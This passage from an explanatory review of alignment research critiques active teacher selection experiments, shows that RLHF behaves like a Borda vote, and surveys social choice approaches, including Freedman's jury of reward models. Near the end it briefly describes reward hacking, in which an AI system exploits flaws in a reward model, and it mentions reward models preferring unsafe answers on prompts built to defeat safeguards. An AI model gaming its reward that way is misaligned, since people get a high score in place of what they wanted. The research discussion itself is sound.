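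The fixed schedule was at a severe disadvantage because all its questions went to the professor with a β of 0.01. Determining whether applications are worth 8 or 6 requires distinguishing a gap of 3 from a gap of 1, and this professor would prefer applications 50.7% of the time with the larger gap and 50.2% with the smaller. Telling those rates apart would take roughly 40,000 answers, and the schedule collects at most 200. Its poor estimates of relevance are therefore weak evidence about fixed schedules in general.

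Switching to the best professor would not have helped the baseline, because it calculates each gap from the rate of mistakes, and a teacher who makes none gives an infinite gap. A fairer test would have included a professor with a β near 1, or a fixed schedule with the same belief updates as ATS.

Part of the lead in reward also comes from timing. The paper gives a discount factor of 0.99 for another comparison on this task. If it also applies here, the first 200 steps, which the longest schedule spends acting at random, carry 87% of the total weight. Avoiding this random start is an advantage of deciding when to ask, but a much simpler rule might achieve most of the same gain.

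It is hard to explain why the two longer schedules ended up choosing the best conference about as often as ATS, although the professor had provided almost no information. The researchers made the first arm the best in all 20 problems, so any tendency in the code to favour it, for instance when breaking ties, would have helped the baselines without any learning. The paper does not discuss this.

The researchers also tested the choice of teacher separately, by comparing ATS with a version that decides when to ask but gets a random professor. The random version usually failed to find the best conference. Since two of the three professors are almost useless, this shows that avoiding bad teachers matters, but not that ATS beats always asking the best one, which was the comparison Barnett and colleagues made. The test also could not reveal much benefit from noisy teachers, because one professor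 errs too rarely to reveal the size of a gap and the others err too often.

ATS responded sensibly to prices. When the researchers charged fees for the professors' answers and then raised them, it asked fewer questions, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

### Testing vaccines

The second application is a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines. The arms are vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine. The items are the patient's possible symptoms, which are no symptoms (worth 8), a cough (3) or a fever (0.5). The teachers are three tests for the disease: a symptom survey (β = 0.36), an antigen test (β = 1.32) and an RT-PCR test (β = 2.54), which detects the virus's genetic material.

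ATS identified vaccine A as the best. The fixed schedules did too, but ran many more tests. A policy that picked arms at random and never tested earned slightly more reward than ATS, but never found out which vaccine worked best. The authors count ATS as the only success, because a trial should both protect its participants and find the best vaccine. But the agent's objective includes only the reward earned during the trial, so a designer who also wants a reliable answer at the end would have to include the value of that answer in the objective.

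Freedman and her coauthors attribute the random policy's result to high testing costs, but the fees in their table are tiny. They write that they multiplied dollar prices by 0.05, but the table fits a factor of 0.005, with a $62 RT-PCR test costing 0.31 instead of 3.1. Testing reduces the agent's reward mainly by using up a turn. Picking an arm at random earns about 6.1 on average and vaccine A earns 7.5, so the agent needs at least four turns with the better vaccine to make up for one test.

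The tests' βs may contain a similar mistake. The authors say they derived them from published accuracy figures, using the gap between the best and worst outcomes. That gap is 7.5 in the table, which would make the survey right 94% of the time and the other two tests right almost always. With a gap of 1, the same βs give accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93%, which look more like those of real tests. If the authors used a gap of 1 to calculate the βs, the simulated tests were much too accurate.

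### Rating the teachers

ATS needs to know each teacher's β, and the paper shows how to estimate it from how often teachers choose the better of two items. In simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, which the authors call accurate. But they rescaled the estimates so that the larger was always exactly 1, which leaves all the error in the smaller one. The method can tell a good teacher from a bad one, but an error of that size means that its estimate for the noisy teacher, whose true β was 0.01, was typically off by at least 0.25.

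Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that ATS works only on small problems, where it can track the probabilities of a limited set of possible rewards and odds. With the neural-network reward models used in RLHF, the agent would have to approximate its beliefs about the network's parameters. The team also chose tasks in which learning the rewards is harder than acting on them, whereas both are hard when training a language model.

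The authors also warn that estimates of a teacher's rationality, β, might track seniority, education or cultural background, and that the system would then stop consulting some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates for bias and limiting how unevenly the system distributes its questions. The danger is greater because the model assumes that all teachers share one reward function and differ only in how well they judge it, so a teacher who wants something different from the others will appear to make many mistakes.

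## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

Like active teacher selection, ordinary RLHF assumes that everyone shares one reward function. If people want different things, the fitting procedure still gives each answer one score, which settles their disagreement for them. The rule that RLHF follows already has a name in social choice theory, the study of voting rules and other ways of turning many people's preferences into one decision.

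### The voting rule inside RLHF

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward learning ranks answers by Borda count. In a Borda election, a voter gives each candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. Suppose 51 people rank three answers A, B, C and 49 people rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total | Fitted reward |
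|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 0 | 102 | 0 |
| B | 51 | 98 | 149 | 0.71 |
| C | 0 | 49 | 49 | -0.80 |

The same majority prefers A to both B and C, but B still wins by 149 points to 102. The last column shows the rewards that best fit these people's comparisons, with β set to 1 and A's reward set to 0. Under these rewards, B should beat A 67% of the time, although only 49% of people prefer B to A. As in Xing's example, B gets a higher reward than A because of its large margin over C.

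The proof relies on the fact that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted rate of winning against a random rival equals its actual rate. Otherwise, a small change to the answer's score would improve the fit. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted rate, the answers that win most often get the highest rewards, and an answer's win rate is equivalent to its Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a June 2026 survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, traces the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

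The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers chosen uniformly at random, a mild penalty on large scores, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. No real system meets these conditions, so the theorem describes a tendency of RLHF, and a trained model may depart from it.

Borda's choice isn't obviously wrong, because B is everyone's first or second choice, while 49 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring compromises, and report the standard criticism that it rewards bland answers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar case, in which the favourite of three out of five people loses, and calls this counterintuitive.

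A vote between two answers does not record how strongly people feel, which partly determines which answer is better for the group. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. This benefits the majority a little but harms the poorer students a lot. The researchers proved that no deterministic method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

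They also tested a case in which the disagreement came from the instructions. Annotators had judged half of a well-known dataset for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. On prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, a reward model trained on the harmlessness half preferred the unsafe answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on both halves. To reduce this, the team estimated a range of scores for each answer and judged it by the low end. The better of two versions of this method cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

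Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reply that the Borda result often doesn't apply in practice, because usually only one person labels each pair. The recorded preference is then 100% for one answer and 0% for the other, and they prove that the reward model gives its highest score to any answer that beats every other. If several people label a pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the result is the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A would win under this rule in the example above.

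Majority labels change the rule, and Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers use them. The argument from single labels is weaker, because if one randomly chosen person compares A with B, the "majority" in the data is that person's opinion, which has a 49% chance of differing from the majority opinion in the population.

### Choosing the rule on purpose

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should choose explicitly how to combine people's feedback, using existing results from social choice theory. The position paper drew on a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's twelve authors, admitted in Interconnects' *Reinventing LLM alignment* that he had had "no idea" that entire subfields of economics studied such problems. Freedman also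 gave a talk for the Foresight Institute in 2024, *Aligning AI to Multiple Principals @ Vision Weekend US 2024*. "Principals" are the people an AI system acts for.

The paper first considers whose feedback to collect. Ideally everyone the system affects would have a say, but developers can usually question only a small group, and so far they have mostly recruited online workers, as the kidney exchange study did. The paper suggests choosing people with the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect or appoint others to give feedback for them. Someone would have to give feedback on behalf of small children and animals.

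Feedback should take a form that is natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Free comments meet the first two conditions but were hard to train on. Sorting answers alphabetically would be easy for people and usable in training, but would reveal nothing about their values. The authors propose letting people choose between formats such as ratings, rankings and written comments, and using a language model to translate them all into ratings.

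There are several points at which a developer could then combine the feedback:

- Before fitting the reward model, a panel ranks the same answers and a voting rule merges the rankings into one.
- After fitting a model that predicts each person's ratings, the developer simulates a representative population and combines the predicted ratings into a reward.
- When a user asks a question, the system generates many candidate answers, simulates a vote on them and returns the winner. This needs no further training of the language model.

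In the paper's example, 23 voters rank three options, and three standard rules for combining their rankings each pick a different winner. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options has every property one might want, so Freedman and her coauthors ask which properties matter most for AI.

One is independence of clones, which means adding a near-copy of an option should not change which of the other options wins. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and Borda handles them badly. In the example with 100 people, B and C are next to each other on every ballot, so they count as clones. C could be a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse. Without C, A beats B by 51 to 49, but adding C makes B the winner.

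Another is resistance to strategic voting. The 51 people who want A could pretend to prefer C to B. The totals would then be 102 for A, 100 for C and 98 for B, and A would win. Every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards this kind of dishonesty, but some rules are more resistant in particular settings. Suppose one person thinks an answer deserves a 3 and two others give it a 6. By reporting 0, the first person can pull the average from 5 down to 4, but the median stays at 6. The authors are less sure that AI developers should insist on anonymity, the requirement that every vote count the same, since some evaluators may know more than others.

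Combining conflicting views could make a system behave inconsistently. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if every voter is consistent. Conitzer and colleagues answer that social choice theorists discovered these problems and also developed tools for preventing them. This is convincing for a single question, because many voting rules always return an ordering without cycles. Arrow's theorem implies, however, that the choice between A and B may then depend on what people think of C. The answer is less complete for a chatbot that handles millions of related questions. Conitzer and colleagues mention that separate votes can add up to a logical contradiction, but they do not work through a way of avoiding it.

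If one system can't serve everyone, each group could build its own. Freedman and her coauthors see some merit in this but warn that it could divide people unnecessarily and that systems with competing goals might conflict.

### Objections and later results

Classical voting theory assumes a fixed list of candidates and a ballot from each voter. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to extrapolate to answers, prompts and people not in its data. This can break even the most basic guarantee, that a unanimous preference is respected. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, standard training can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers. The same few weights have to fit every comparison, so one on which all annotators agree may have little influence on them. The theorem shows that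 such cases exist but not how common they are.

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) extends Arrow's result to decisions based on a sample of people and issues, so sampling does not avoid the trade-offs. It also shows that the sample has to grow with the complexity of the system choosing on people's behalf, since a flexible system can fit the sampled opinions without representing everyone else's.

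Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average benefit a method can lose when people differ. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. When β is 10, some populations would get only about a fifth of the benefit they could have had. The limit rises with β because, as with Barnett's teachers, people who rarely err do not reveal how much better one answer is.

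Standard RLHF does worse than this limit. Its distortion is at least about β, and can grow exponentially in β when training includes the usual restriction that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, reaches the limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority vote, so it always picks A in the example above. Its guarantee only covers the worst case, so A isn't necessarily the better choice in that example. If the 49 would suffer badly under A, Borda's compromise has the higher average.

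Asking each person for more information may help more than changing the rule for combining preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, but one is not. A developer could then pursue other goals, such as protecting the worst off. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a way to build such goals into a system and illustrates it with real preferences about kidney allocation, food donation, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

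Other critics doubt that combined preferences are the right target. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that people reward flattery and confident errors, so AI systems should first be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, even if a vote would favour something else. But they leave disagreements about legitimate trade-offs to human values, and a system that serves many people still needs a way to settle those disagreements. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) puts the burden of proof on advocates of democratic methods, who would have to show that people end up better off and that decisions by experts could not bring the same benefits. Conitzer and colleagues expect voting to produce fairer systems, more accurate feedback and wider acceptance, but they offer no evidence from AI systems that it does.

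### A jury of reward models

Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* builds a version of the third proposal, the vote held when a user asks a question. It also addresses changes in values over time, which the position paper leaves aside. Freedman asks readers to imagine that researchers had built AI in 1956 and given it the values of their time. Its continued use would have entrenched those values. Repeating the whole training process after every shift in opinion would be expensive, and developers might put it off.

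The first of the method's three stages learns a small set of shared reward components, V, from many people's comparisons. Each person *n* also gets a short list of weights, w(n), and their reward function is the weighted sum

R(n) = w(n) × V

The procedure uses the Boltzmann formula to fit the components and weights jointly. Adding a person then requires estimating only a few weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough.

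In the second stage, a language model writes several candidate answers, and a jury of these personal reward models votes on them. Each juror ranks all the candidates, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those votes to those jurors' next choices. Near-identical answers don't split the vote under this rule, a property called independence of clones.

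The third stage happens later, when new people answer some of the original questions. The method keeps V fixed, fits weights for the newcomers, and adds the newcomers to the pool of possible jurors.

### Three invented centuries

Nobody has preference data from the future, so Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the past. The six reward components were care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, which psychologists use to describe moral differences between present-day populations. Freedman chose the weights for each century by hand. The 16th-century group was 75% traditionalists and 25% reformists, the 20th-century group was half traditionalists and half liberals, and the 21st-century group was 70% progressives and 30% conservatives.

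A language model wrote the answers, and each answer received a score from -2 to 2 on every component. One answer, to the question of whether the law should punish blasphemy, calls blasphemy a poison that defiles the commonwealth. The answer scores 2 for purity, 1 for authority, 1 for proportionality and -1 for care. The average 16th-century traditionalist has weights of 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 on these components, so its reward is 3.9. For the average 21st-century progressive, the reward is -2.6.

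The fitted reward models put 91% of pairs of answers in the same order as the true reward function for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st. Ten answers to a question make 45 pairs, so a typical juror gets four to six of them wrong. The test was easy because the method was given the true components and had to find only the weights. In real use it would have to learn the components too.

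Freedman then drew juries of 30, 200 times each, to vote on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. For juries from a single century, plurality, Borda, instant runoff and Copeland all had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. For juries drawn equally from all three centuries, they agreed in only one case of three. The table gives the number of the mixed juries' most frequent winner and how often it won:

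| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 (55%) | 6 (67%) | 8 (66%) | 8 (66%) |
| Marriage | 4 (47%) | 4 (41%) | 6 (70%) | 6 (80%) |
| Witchcraft | 3 (63%) | 3 (88%) | 3 (93%) | 3 (81%) |

On both gender equality and marriage, the two rules that depend on first choices picked the favourite of the 16th-century juries, and the other two picked the favourite of the 20th-century juries. The 16th-century jurors agreed with one another much more than the others did, which probably helped them unite behind one first choice. Under instant runoff, the most frequent answer on marriage won only 41% of the time, so a different set of 30 jurors would often have produced a different answer.

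Freedman suggests that the choice of rule matters more when jurors are diverse, but the results do not clearly support this. The 20th-century jurors were almost as divided as the mixed juries, with average correlations between their rankings of 0.08 or 0.09, but all four rules agreed on every question. Among single-century juries, the rules disagreed only twice, both times for 21st-century juries, whose jurors' rankings were more alike (correlations of 0.49 and 0.40). Freedman acknowledges that the experiment is too small to draw general conclusions about when the rule matters.

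### Keeping the jury up to date

If values change steadily, old jurors become unrepresentative. Freedman proposes recruiting N people at each time step and keeping only those from the last ω steps, a period called the window. The jury's error is the distance between its mix of values and the current population's, measured by how far one mix would have to move to become the other. Freedman proves that

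error ≤ estimation + sampling + (ω − 1)δ/2

Estimation error arises because each juror's fitted weights differ from their true ones. Sampling error arises because a limited number of jurors cannot perfectly represent the population they are drawn from. Staleness arises because the population may have changed since some jurors were recruited. If it can change by at most δ per step, someone recruited *j* steps ago came from a population at most *j*δ away from today's, so staleness averages at most (ω − 1)δ/2 over a window of ω steps. With δ at 0.02, that is 0.09 for a window of 10 steps and 0.49 for a window of 50, on a scale where 2 means opposite values.

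A longer window adds jurors, which reduces sampling error, but it also increases staleness. The best length balances the two and is shorter when values change faster. If sampling error falls at the rate Freedman expects, halving it with six components would take more than 32 times as many jurors. An operator would also need to estimate δ to choose the window, but nobody knows how fast values will change.

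The bound applies to the jury's values, not its decisions, so a small difference between jury and population can still change the winner of a close vote. The method also represents people only through the original components, so it would miss a new moral concern that no combination of them can express. Because jurors submit rankings, someone with a lot at stake has no more influence than someone who barely cares. An accurate jury of the college chatbot's users could, for example, vote against mentioning Pell Grants.

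Freedman has not yet tested the method on real annotators or on any real change in values, and plans to use historical polling data. Another untested suggestion is that juries might resist reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in a reward model to get a high score without doing what people want. A flaw in one juror should matter little if the others don't share it, and a system that appeals to only a few jurors would leave a visible pattern in the votes. But the jurors are all built from the same components, so a flaw in one component could affect many of them. The AI system also writes the list of candidate answers, and the jury can choose only from that list.
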